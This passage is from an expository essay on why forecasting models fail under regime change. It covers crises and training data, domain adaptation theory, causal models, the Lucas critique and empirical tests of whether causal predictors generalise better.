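future error − training error = (future crisis share − training crisis share) × (crisis error − calm error)

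Suppose crises make up 2% of the training period and 30% of the future, and a model is wrong 5% of the time in calm periods and 40% of the time in crises. Its training error is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.057. Its future error is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.155. The increase of 0.098 equals 0.28 × 0.35, consistent with the identity. None of this increase comes from overfitting, because both errors are averages over whole distributions, not a sample.

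Poudel infers that all models of a class will get worse together and that the remedy is to change the mix of the training data. This goes too far, because the second factor depends on the model. A cruder model that was wrong 12% of the time in both regimes would have about twice the fitted model's training error (0.12 against 0.057) but a lower future error (0.12 against 0.155). Changing the mix may not improve the forecasts either. If the modeller reweights the record so that crises make up 30% of it, the fitted model's training error rises to 0.155. This is a realistic estimate of its future error, but the forecasts improve only if refitting on the reweighted data reduces the crisis error.

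The calculation also assumes that the model's error rate in the next crisis will be the same as in earlier ones. A modeller whose records contain no crisis cannot estimate that rate.

### Two worlds with the same calm

Suppose a forecaster must predict each month whether the price of gold will rise or fall. No large bank fails in calm periods, but in a crisis, 40% of months follow the failure of a large bank. Consider two worlds that differ only in what gold does in those months. It always rises in world A and always falls in world B. The forecaster has records only from calm periods.

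1. The records contain no month that follows a bank failure, so worlds A and B produce the same records with the same probabilities.
2. Any method of learning from those records must therefore treat the two worlds alike. If it predicts a rise after a bank failure with probability q in world A, it does so with probability q in world B.
3. After a bank failure the forecast is wrong with probability 1 − q in world A and q in world B. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the forecast is wrong half the time or more.
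4. If 30% of future months are crisis months, 12% of all months will follow a bank failure. In one of the worlds, the forecaster will make at least 6 more errors per 100 months than someone who knew which world it was.

The argument does not depend on the length of the record or on whether the method is a one-parameter rule or a neural network. A thousand years of calm data would leave the 6 errors unchanged. Poudel proves a general version, in which the unavoidable loss is the probability of a crisis multiplied by a measure of how far crisis inputs differ from calm ones.

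The result concerns the worse of two worlds. A forecaster who always predicts a rise will be right every time in world A, even though the records gave no reason to choose that forecast. Any data from a crisis also weaken the argument, and here a single month after a bank failure would show which world it was. Poudel shows that when outcomes are noisier, the loss shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, the number of roughly independent blocks in the record. That number can be small because neighbouring days mostly belong to the same regime. With a 1% daily chance of entering a crisis and a 4% chance of leaving it, Poudel's formula gives ten blocks for eight years of trading, or 2,000 days.

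This is a limited form of the problem of induction. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because any such proof would have to assume that it will. Learning theorists usually make this assumption explicitly, by supposing that new data come from the same distribution as the old. The argument about gold relies on the assumption for calm months and shows that it doesn't help with other months.

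### What an extra assumption can do

Research on domain adaptation, which means training on data from one source and predicting on another, asks what would have to link the two sources. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when a model trained on one source should be expected to do well on another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a simple form of the group's answer. With high probability,

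error on new data ≤ best training error + estimation error + change in relation + distance

The best training error is the lowest error that any rule available to the method could achieve on the training distribution. The estimation error comes from having a finite sample, and it is the only term that more training data reduce. The change in relation is the average difference between the old and new values of P(Y given X), measured over the old inputs. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new input distributions give to any one event. In the gold example the distance is 0.12, because months after a bank failure have probability 0 in the records and 0.12 in the future. A forecaster who guessed the wrong direction in all of those months, and only those, would have exactly that error. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a model's actual error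 may be much lower.

A learner can fail on a new source even if P(Y given X) never changes. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, even for a learner that can see inputs from the new source without their outcomes. The learner also needs the two sets of inputs to be similar, and at least one rule it can choose must have a low error on both sources. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), without such a rule the learner can be wrong more than half the time, even if the inputs are similar and P(Y given X) is fixed.

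A model can fail even when new inputs cover the same range as the old ones and the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed. In an extreme example, a lender knows its applicants only by number. Odd-numbered applicants always repay and even-numbered ones always default, but all the odd-numbered ones apply this year and all the even-numbered ones apply next year. If the lender's method can only divide the range of numbers at a single point, it will learn from this year's applicants to predict repayment for everyone, and will be wrong about every applicant next year.

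The usual correction for covariate shift has a similar weakness. It weights each training case by the probability of its inputs in the new data divided by their probability in the old. If a type of borrower rises from 1% to 20% of applicants, each training case of that type gets a weight of 20, and a handful of cases may dominate the fit. A type with no training cases can't be reweighted. Ben David and colleagues show that two tasks can look identical in the training data even though reweighting greatly improves predictions in one and ruins them in the other.

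Further assumptions could help the gold forecaster choose between the worlds. The forecaster could assume that gold responds to a bank failure as it does to milder bad news, only more strongly, or that it will do what it did in another country's banking crisis. Knowing who buys gold after a bank failure, and why, might also rule out one of the worlds. Each approach assumes that some relation holds in both calm and crisis, and calm data from one country cannot test that.

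Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that inputs from the new source also help, even without outcomes. They find that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. A bank can collect inputs from a crisis only once the crisis has begun.

### A test on 25 years of share prices

Poudel tested the identity on the daily closing prices of ten share indices from 2000 to 2025. A two-state Hamilton model labelled each day calm or crisis based on its return and recent volatility. Poudel trained five types of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise the next day, then tested them on the following two years. Repeating this across the data gave 84 test windows.

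For each window, Poudel calculated a penalty by multiplying the difference in crisis share between the training and future periods by a measure of how easily a classifier could tell calm days from crisis days. When Poudel used the crisis share that actually occurred, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the gap between future and training error. A version that used only the training data had a correlation of 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the classifier could tell the two kinds of day apart about 96% of the time.

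The correlation of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks. The classifier's measure hardly varied, so the penalty was roughly proportional to the difference in crisis shares, and by the identity the gap is that difference multiplied by another number. The penalty and the gap would correlate even if the other number were random. Poudel also calculated the "training error" from the model's calm and crisis errors in the test years, so the gap leaves out any failure that occurs because the new crisis is unlike the old ones.

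The estimate made beforehand was also flawed. It used the chance of entering a crisis the next day (1% with the probabilities used earlier) instead of the share of crisis days over the next two years (20%). The long-run share implied by the fitted model would have been a better choice, but it is usually close to the share in the training data, so the predicted difference would have been near zero in almost every window. We can't tell from the frequencies in a record that the record is unrepresentative. A useful forecast of the crisis share would need some other signal that changes before a crisis begins.

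### Signals before a crisis

Bank failures provide the strongest evidence that such signals exist. Correia and colleagues collected balance sheets for about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. Given one bank that would fail within a year and one that would not, simple regressions on accounting measures and economic conditions ranked the failing bank as riskier 86% of the time before federal deposit insurance, and 90–95% of the time in the modern data. They did almost as well on years later than those used to fit them. In both eras, a bank in the top 5% for both insolvency risk and dependence on funding that was expensive and likely to be withdrawn had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years.

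Deposit insurance was a large regime change, and it altered some relations. Deposits at failing banks fell by an average of 13% just before failure in the years before deposit insurance, but by only 2% after it was introduced. Banks with weak finances were still more likely to fail. This is consistent with the argument about gold, because the records contained thousands of failures and the later ones resembled the earlier ones. It is also easier to identify weak banks than to predict when many will fail together. When Correia and colleagues added up their forecasts for individual banks, the total explained 40% of the variation in the overall failure rate. They attribute the predictability partly to depositors and supervisors being slow to react, so it might shrink if depositors and supervisors started to use the forecasts.

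Forecasts of market stress have a weaker record. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), Gaston Gelos and Andreas Schrimpf of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, write that older warning systems often raised false alarms or missed new sources of risk. They are more hopeful about two machine-learning models from the BIS, and each of them helped build one. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees, to forecast the whole range of possible stress in three American markets. Their error, on a measure suited to such forecasts, was up to 27% lower than that of models that use only a series' own past.

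The other BIS model is a neural network with more than 100 daily inputs. Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, trained it on data up to the end of 2020 to forecast disruption in currency trading 60 business days ahead. Its forecasts rose before the banking failures of March 2023, although none of its inputs related directly to banks. It missed the onset of COVID-19, which was in its training period. From 2021, its errors both overall and on ten dates of market stress were larger than those of a simple autoregression that in effect repeated the latest value. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the network is useful for predicting the direction of future stress but less so for predicting its level. Its inputs had also shifted; for example, the daily variability of one measure of mispricing, for the euro and the Australian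 dollar, was on average half as large in the test years as in training.

A signal can also work in one crisis and fail in another. Mazumder and Mazumder (2026), in *Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress*, turned each 500-day stretch of American share returns into a cloud of points and counted the loops in its shape. They set the warning threshold using data from 2003 to 2006. In 2007–2010, the number of loops ranked a period before a crash above other periods 82% of the time. In the COVID-19 shock of 2020 it did so less than 1% of the time, so the ranking was almost always reversed, and in 2022 it was no better than chance. The samples are small, with only 10 periods before a crash in 2007–2010, and those overlap heavily. Mazumder and Mazumder suggest that the 2008 crisis built up slowly inside the markets while the 2020 shock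 came quickly from outside, but they also allow that settings chosen on the earlier data may not suit a more volatile market.

Counting only the crises that a signal caught can make the signal look better than it is. *ASRI* (2026) reports that its risk index for cryptocurrencies, with thresholds set on earlier data, crossed its threshold before all four crises tested, by about 26 days on average. But for two of them, the collapses of Terra/Luna and of Celsius and Three Arrows Capital, the index raised so many alarms that *ASRI* does not count the result as evidence of practical warning skill.

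Detecting a regime change that has already happened is easier, but still difficult from prices alone. Yi and colleagues compiled 26 changes in American monetary policy between 2010 and 2024 and tried to date them from 14 financial and economic series. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of changes found with the share of detections that were correct and has a maximum of 1. Four standard statistical methods scored between 0.46 and 0.68. A language model that read the Federal Reserve's minutes, combined with a statistical check on its proposals, scored 0.82.

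This advantage may not carry over to live use. The check compares the 90 days before a proposed date with the 90 days after it, so it cannot be completed until those later 90 days have passed. The Federal Reserve also publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting. The language model's training data probably included accounts of these policy changes, too. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the minutes cannot reveal a change that starts in the markets and that no policymaker has written about.

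## Causal structure: how a model can predict well without it

A forecaster with no records from a crisis has to assume that some relation from calm times will still hold. Knowing the causes can help them choose which one, because a change in one mechanism may leave the others unchanged. But a model can predict well without representing any mechanism correctly, so accurate forecasts are weak evidence that it has the mechanisms right.

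### Equations with a direction

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. The model also specifies the probability distribution of the noise terms. A causal graph is a diagram of this structure, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

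Suppose a health agency wants to estimate this week's flu cases in a town before the laboratory results arrive. X is the number of infected visitors who came to the town, Y is the number of cases, and Z is the number of online searches for flu symptoms. The agency records each as a difference from its usual level, in suitable units. The equations are

Y = X + e

Z = Y + u

and the graph is X → Y → Z. X, e and u are independent and normally distributed, with averages of 0 and variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. Y therefore has a variance of 2 and Z has a variance of 2.25.

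Each equation describes a mechanism that runs from cause to effect. We can rewrite the first one as X = Y − e, but curing the town's patients would not reduce the number of visitors who had already come. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. If a vaccination campaign holds cases at three units below their usual level, Y = −3 replaces Y = X + e. The equation for Z still holds, so searches fall to an average of −3, while X stays the same.

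An invariant relation stays the same across a set of regimes, and a claim of invariance means little unless it specifies that set. Y = X + e is invariant across regimes that differ only in how many visitors come or why people search, but not across regimes with and without the vaccination campaign.

### A predictor that uses an effect

The best predictor of Y from X and Z is 0.2X + 0.8Z. As an estimate of Y, X has an error variance of 1 and Z has an error variance of 0.25, so Z gets four times the weight. The mean squared error is 0.2, compared with 1 for a prediction from X alone and 2 for always guessing the average.

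Now suppose a television drama about a pandemic sets off waves of searches that have nothing to do with local cases. Z stops depending on Y but keeps its variance of 2.25. The error of the best predictor becomes

Y − 0.2X − 0.8Z = 0.8X + e − 0.8Z

and its variance is 0.64 + 1 + 0.64 × 2.25 = 3.08. The agency would have done better to ignore both inputs and guess the average. The last column of the table shows a different change, in which a new strain of flu adds 3 to Y every week and searches again follow cases.

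| Predictor of Y | Original error | Z stops depending on Y | Y rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2X + 0.8Z | 0.2 | 3.08 | 0.56 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Always 0 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The weights 0.2 and 0.8 come from the true distribution rather than a sample, so the model is not overfitting noise. The searches alone would not reveal the change, since Z has the same average and variance as before. The agency could detect it without waiting for the laboratory by comparing X with Z, because their correlation drops from 0.67 to 0.

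The new strain reverses the ranking of the two predictors. The one that uses only the cause has an error of 10, while the one that uses searches has an error of 0.56, because searches rise along with cases. Relying on causes protects the forecast only if the mechanism that produces Y stays the same, and theorems linking causal models to robustness need an assumption of this kind.

### Three graphs for one set of data

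The agency's records could not show that X → Y → Z is the right graph, because two other models produce the same joint distribution of X, Y and Z. In the table, a and b are noise terms with variances of 0.22 and 0.5. The last two columns give the averages if someone holds Y at −3.

| Graph | Equations | Average X | Average Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y = X + e, Z = Y + u | 0 | −3 |
| Z → Y → X | Y = 0.89Z + a, X = 0.5Y + b | −1.5 | 0 |
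| X ← Y → Z | X = 0.5Y + b, Z = Y + u | −1.5 | −3 |

In all three models the best predictor is 0.2X + 0.8Z and its error is 0.2. No amount of data from this regime would distinguish between them, yet they predict different effects of vaccination. The data do rule out some graphs. If X and Z both caused Y with no link between them, they would be uncorrelated, but here their correlation is 0.67.

Background knowledge also eliminates Z → Y → X, because searching for symptoms does not give people flu. In both remaining graphs, vaccination would reduce searches to −3, so the agency can predict this effect without knowing the whole structure. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, defines the answer to a question about mechanisms as identified by the evidence when every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions implies that answer.

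McCormick's example is the theory that bad air causes disease. In the nineteenth century, foul smells predicted outbreaks, and better sanitation often improved health, so the everyday evidence fitted both the bad-air theory and the germ theory. Recording more outbreaks of the same kind would not have shown which theory was right. The germ theory became convincing when new evidence separated the smells from exposure to particular microbes.

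### Frisch, Haavelmo and the accelerator pedal

Economists discussed this problem decades before the modern theory of causal graphs. In 1938 the economist Ragnar Frisch criticised a statistical study of business cycles that Jan Tinbergen had made for the League of Nations. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) recounts that Frisch called a system of equations autonomous if one equation can change without changing the others. Frisch thought Tinbergen had found only relations that depended on several mechanisms working together.

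Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to explain autonomy. Tests on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. A driver could use this relation to hold a chosen speed but would learn nothing about the engine from it. The relation might fail after a change in any working part, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still apply.

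Haavelmo defined a relation's degree of autonomy as the share of plausible structures of the economy in which it would hold. A relation derived by combining others can never be more autonomous than the least autonomous of them. The agency's rule, 0.2X + 0.8Z, combines the mechanism behind cases with the mechanism behind searches, and its weights are right only while both stay the same.

A relation with little autonomy can still last for decades if nothing disturbs it, so a long record is poor evidence of autonomy. Haavelmo considered the search for autonomous relations a matter of "intuition and factual knowledge". Kawalec notes that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, credits Haavelmo with treating equations as hypothetical experiments that can answer policy questions.

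### The Lucas critique

The best-known application of this idea concerns the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. The economist A. W. Phillips found in almost a century of data that unemployment was low when inflation was high. This suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed how such a relation could be real and still disappear when a government tried to exploit it. His argument uses output, which tends to be high when unemployment is low.

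1. Many sellers trade in separate markets. Each wants to produce more when its own price rises relative to prices in general, but not when all prices rise together.
2. A seller sees its own price immediately but not the general price level, so it cannot tell how much of an unexpected rise is local.
3. The seller's best guess is that a fraction θ of the surprise is local, where θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²). Here τ² is the variance of local price movements and σ² is the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, θ is 0.5.
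4. Averaged over all markets, the local movements cancel. The percentage by which output exceeds its normal level is then β × θ × (inflation − expected inflation), where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a perceived gain.
5. Suppose β is 1, θ is 0.5, and sellers expect 2% inflation because it has averaged 2% for years. The data then follow the line 0.5 × inflation − 1. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal.
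6. The government now raises inflation to 6% permanently. The line predicts that output will stay 2% above normal, and this is correct until sellers adjust. Once they expect 6%, output returns to normal and the data follow a new line, 0.5 × inflation − 3.

More erratic policy would also change the slope. If σ² tripled, θ would fall to 0.25 and each point of unexpected inflation would raise output by half as much, even though the sellers' response β and their way of guessing stayed the same. The fitted line had little autonomy because it combined the sellers' behaviour with the government's old policy. The University of Oslo's *Main research areas* describes the Lucas critique as a special case of Haavelmo's argument.

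Lucas also estimated how large such errors could be. The standard method of evaluating an investment tax credit assumed that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. If firms knew that it would be available only about one year in six, they would hurry to invest while it lasted. In Lucas's calculation, introducing the credit would then stimulate about 4.5 times as much investment as the standard method implied. A model with slower adjustment would probably give a smaller ratio.

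Before the 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman predicted that the Phillips curve would break down if people came to expect inflation. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that American inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and that unemployment peaked at 9% soon afterwards. Models from the late 1960s had predicted that 4% inflation would go with 4% unemployment.

These models forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. Lucas objected to using them to compare policies, not to their short-term forecasts. The same reasoning applies to private models, such as those mortgage lenders used, when people change their behaviour in response to the models.

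### How much the critique matters in practice

Many of Lucas's opponents accepted the logic but asked for evidence that the effect was large. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) describes several of their tests. Alan Blinder fitted American inflation from 1955 to 1987 to past inflation and unemployment, and found no statistically significant change in the coefficients. Olivier Blanchard started with a Phillips curve estimated in 1978 and added later years one at a time. The coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982, even though Paul Volcker had tightened monetary policy sharply after taking over the Federal Reserve in 1979. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change.

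Blanchard accepted that a stable Phillips curve might mean only that expectations had little effect on wages. Other Keynesians pointed to oil shocks as a simpler explanation for the 1970s. These raise prices and reduce output at the same time, so inflation and unemployment can rise together even if people form expectations as before.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched the articles that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence for the critique. But Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used much longer records, from 1857 for Britain and 1892 for the United States, and found large shifts in wage equations. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. Both events were larger changes of regime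 than most post-war ones.

The lack of visible breaks in post-war data may also reflect weak tests. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which people looked ahead, so the critique applied by construction. Halfway through each simulation, the central bank changed its policy by about as much as the Federal Reserve had historically. Rudebusch then fitted a model based only on past values and applied a Chow test, which checks whether the coefficients differ between the two halves. The median rate at which the test detected a break was 6%, barely above the 5% expected by chance. Blinder's failure to find a break is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

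Rudebusch was more favourable to the old models, because the coefficients changed too little to matter much economically. That conclusion depends on the size of the policy change. Estimates of the Federal Reserve's early policy implied such a weak response to inflation that the simulated economy would have been unstable, so Rudebusch assumed a stronger one. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the weak response and simulated a switch to a strong one. The switch changed the size of the model's errors as well as its coefficients, and standard tests often missed the break because they assumed that the errors had constant variance. After correcting for the change in variance, they found evidence for the critique in both simulated and real American data.

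A model that ignores expectations may therefore be adequate for small policy changes within a familiar range. Rudebusch warns against using such a model to evaluate policies outside historical experience, where a government would most need advice.

### Friedman's thermostat

A cause can have a strong effect on something and yet show no association with it. Milton Friedman compared a central bank to a thermostat, and the economist Nick Rowe turned the comparison into a story about a driver, which Washington Monthly quotes. The driver presses the accelerator going uphill and eases off going downhill, so the car's speed stays almost constant. A passenger who recorded only the pedal and the speed would find no correlation between them.

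Let S be the change in speed, F the effect of extra fuel, G the slowing effect of the slope and w the effect of gusts that the driver cannot anticipate:

S = F − G + w

A good driver sets F equal to G, which leaves S = w, so neither the pedal nor the slope is correlated with speed. Recording both does not help, because they always move together and any equal and opposite pair of coefficients fits the data equally well. The separate effects are not identifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine their values.

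The result can be worse if the driver also compensates for steady headwinds that the passenger does not record. The pedal and the slope no longer move together exactly, so a regression can estimate both effects, but it will estimate both as zero. More data will only make this wrong answer more precise. If the driver's foot also trembled at random, each tremble would act as a small experiment, and the regression would show that the pedal has some effect. It would still underestimate that effect, because the unrecorded headwinds would cancel the effect of part of the pedal's movement.

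Suppose the slope has a variance of 4 and the gusts have a variance of 0.1. A model that always predicts no change in speed has a mean squared error of 0.1 while the driver is careful. If the driver falls asleep with a foot resting on the pedal, the error rises to 4.1.

According to *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, Friedman thought the Federal Reserve acquired its thermostat in about 1985. Before then, its erratic control of the money supply had been a major cause of unstable prices. Afterwards, it adjusted the money supply to offset changes in output and in how quickly people spent money. *Control and Correlation* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2022) extends the argument to every effective control system, such as a sailor holding a boat on course in a changing wind.

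A pedal connected to nothing would produce the same record, so the missing correlation does not prove that a controller is at work. Holding the pedal still on a hill would distinguish the two cases, but few central banks would agree to hold policy fixed during an economic shock.

### Whether the structure was ever there

Models that fail in this way often never represented the system's causal structure, although people sometimes describe the failures as a "loss of causal structure". The composite model of the gearbox never represented the gears, and a Phillips curve drawn through past inflation and unemployment never represented the sellers' expectations.

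Other models start with a causal structure and lose it as their owners improve the fit. Suppose the health agency begins with Y = X, in which the coefficient of 1 is the true effect of one more infected visitor. It then adds searches, because they reduce the error from 1 to 0.2, and when it refits the model, the coefficient on visitors falls to 0.2. An official who mistook this for the effect of visitors would expect a travel ban to prevent only a fifth of the cases it would actually prevent.

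Lucas described a similar process in economic forecasting. Theory suggested the form of the equations for consumption, investment and wages. When an equation's predictions were too high for several periods in a row, forecasters lowered its intercept by the average error. These corrections made the forecasts of the Wharton model, a large model of the American economy, more accurate than those from its published equations alone. Lucas thought it would be foolish not to make them, but the corrected intercept reflected whatever had recently changed, for any reason.

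Removing terms can do the same damage. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is the effect it would have if it changed, from its factual influence in a particular set of data, which may be close to zero because the factor hardly varied. Economists who found their theory more complicated than the data required would discard the terms that seemed to have no effect, and so lose the explanation of a later break. The driver's pedal varies constantly, but a modeller who started with S = F − G and deleted every term with an estimated coefficient of zero would make the same mistake.

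It can be hard to tell whether a model has lost its structure or had the wrong one from the start. After Lucas's critique, many economists built models from the decisions of individual households and firms, expecting the parameters to stay the same when policy changed. Rudebusch notes that several of these models have failed stability tests. Samuel Hurtado, of the Bank of Spain, re-estimated a standard one as if economists had been using it through the 1970s. Its parameters shifted markedly, including some meant to describe technology and preferences, and the model behaved much like an old Phillips curve. The equations may have been wrong from the start, or they may have been sound and refitting made their parameters absorb changes the model left out.

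This distinction affects how each model can be repaired. The health agency can delete searches from its model and return to Y = X, but the owners of the gearbox model have no earlier version to restore, so they would have to open the gearbox.

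## Whether causal knowledge protects a forecast

Rebuilding a model on direct causes is worthwhile only if the rebuilt model forecasts better after a change. It will if the change leaves the mechanism behind the outcome unchanged but badly disrupts the other associations. In tests on real data, though, models that used every available input have usually forecast better than those limited to direct causes. After a location shift, even a correct causal model can forecast less accurately than a very crude rule.

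### The safest choice against changes elsewhere

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give conditions under which the relation between an outcome and its direct causes is invariant. Suppose the outcome Y follows the equation

Y = g(direct causes) + ε

where g is a fixed function and ε is noise. The relation holds in every regime if the model includes all the direct causes, no intervention acts on Y itself, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. The proof is short. Interventions on other variables replace the equations for those variables and leave the equation for Y in place. A forecaster who uses g therefore makes an error of ε, which has the same distribution as before, however far the inputs have moved.

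Leaving out one direct cause can break the guarantee. Suppose a farm's yield equals rainfall plus fertiliser, in suitable units, and the farmer has always matched the fertiliser to the rain. A model with rainfall as its only input will predict a yield of twice the rainfall. If the government bans fertiliser, that forecast will be twice the actual yield, even though rainfall is a cause of yield.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that an invariant relation gives the safest forecast. Let S be a set of inputs, such as the direct causes, for which the distribution of Y given S is the same in every regime, old or new. Let N be the remaining inputs. Predicting the average of Y given S then has the lowest worst-case squared error of any method. The proof finds a bad regime for every rival:

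1. Take any regime, and any rival predictor that also uses N.
2. Construct a second regime in which S and Y behave exactly as in the original one, while N keeps its own distribution but has no connection with S or Y. The assumption permits such a regime.
3. N now carries no information about Y, so the rival cannot beat the average of Y given S.
4. The predictor based on S ignores N, so its error is the same in both regimes. Whatever error it makes in any regime, the rival does at least as badly in another, and the rival's worst case cannot be better.

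The television drama that detached flu searches from flu cases created a regime of this kind.

Most forecasters will never face the worst case, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also studied average error. In their example, one input is an effect of Y, and the strength of that effect varies from task to task. If the strength averages zero, the causal predictor does at least as well on average as a regression on all the inputs. Otherwise, they guarantee this only if the strength varies enough between tasks.

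Tests on real data also gave mixed results. One task was to predict the activity of yeast genes from the activity of other genes after experimenters had deleted one of the inputs. In 269 problems, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but was not a cause. In these, the invariant method made fewer severe errors than ordinary regression. In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause, and ordinary regression did well. On a dataset about schools, looking for invariant relations brought no gain, perhaps because the tasks differed too little.

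The guarantee depends on the distribution of Y given S staying the same in the new regime, and old data cannot show whether it will. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove much about an unseen task without such an assumption.

### Why a robust agent must have a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the stronger claim that an agent cannot cope with a wide enough range of shifts without causal knowledge. The agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the best achievable expected payoff minus the agent's expected payoff. A shift is an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding 2. A shift can also be a mixture, which chooses among several such interventions at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

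In almost all problems of this type, if the agent has no regret under any of these shifts, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions give an approximate model, which may omit very weak causal links. The model's largest possible error grows in proportion to the regret.

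A betting example shows how decisions can reveal a mechanism. An agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1 and wins $1 if it is right. An observer wants to know p, the probability that Y = 1 after an intervention sets X to 1.

1. The observer asks how the agent would bet under a mixture that sets Y to 0 with probability m and otherwise sets X to 1.
2. The probability that Y = 1 is then (1 − m) × p.
3. The best bet is 1 while this probability exceeds 0.5, and 0 once it is lower. If the agent switches at m = 0.375, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.
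4. The observer repeats the procedure with X set to 0. If the switch now comes at m = 1/6, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.6. It was 0.8 with X set to 1, so X affects Y.

An agent with a regret of up to 5 cents might switch at any m for which (1 − m) × p is between 0.475 and 0.525. If it switched at m = 0.375, we could infer only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore them. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine its payoff, which excludes a central bank setting interest rates or a fund large enough to move prices. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this second assumption, which mainly simplifies the proof. The theorem applies to "almost all" decision problems; the exceptions are finely balanced ones in which a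 variable affects the outcome but never the expected payoff.

A forecaster can be good without having a causal model. The agent in the theorem copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe, and a forecaster that has to handle only one kind of shock may need to know much less. The theorem also does not show how to learn the model. If the training data are not enough to determine the causal structure, no training method can reliably produce such an agent, so a long record from one regime will not be enough without further assumptions. Finally, the theorem concerns what an observer could work out from the agent's decisions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a neural network contains a recognisable model of the world.

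### Sixteen tasks on which more inputs did better

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, which are groups or settings with different data distributions. One task is to predict who receives food stamps in a US region that was not in the training data, and another is to predict diabetes in a different racial group.

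For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort the inputs by whether they cause the outcome. Of the 25 inputs in the diabetes data, they classed four as clear causes: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13, including weight and exercise, were arguable causes, often because diabetes may also affect them. Six, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes. Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models on different sets of inputs, chose the best using only data from the training domain, and tested them in both domains.

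Models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models that added the arguable causes beat models limited to the clear causes. Using only causes did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, models with all the inputs lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models limited to the clear causes. The model limited to clear causes had the smaller drop only in predicting hospital deaths, where it predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome.

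Adding effects of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such inputs. By themselves, the effects predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Training methods designed to find invariant relations did not help. The method of Peters and colleagues did not help either. It looks for sets of inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training domain, and keeps only the inputs that all those sets share. Nastl and Hardt ran it on six tasks, and it found a cause in only one.

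One exception counted against causal selection. When Nastl and Hardt predicted whether students would answer a question correctly, accuracy in new schools rose after they removed the skill being tested, such as rounding numbers, from the model's inputs. The skill almost certainly affects the result, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

Nastl and Hardt argue that their results are consistent with the theorems because data of this kind rarely meet the theorems' assumptions. They also suggest a simple reason why the full models succeeded. If domains differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the others, and a flexible model with plenty of data can get close to it. In their simulations, causal inputs gave better predictions only when a strong shift changed the variables caused by the outcome and nothing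 else.

The models being compared also differ in how much information they receive, not just in whether their inputs are causes. Two of the hospital tasks have 7,491 inputs, of which Nastl and Hardt classed five as clear causes. A model limited to those five may predict worse simply because it has too little information about the patient. It also almost certainly lacks some direct causes, so the theorem of Peters and colleagues does not apply to it. But forecasters will rarely have a complete list of causes either, so the theorem will rarely apply to their models.

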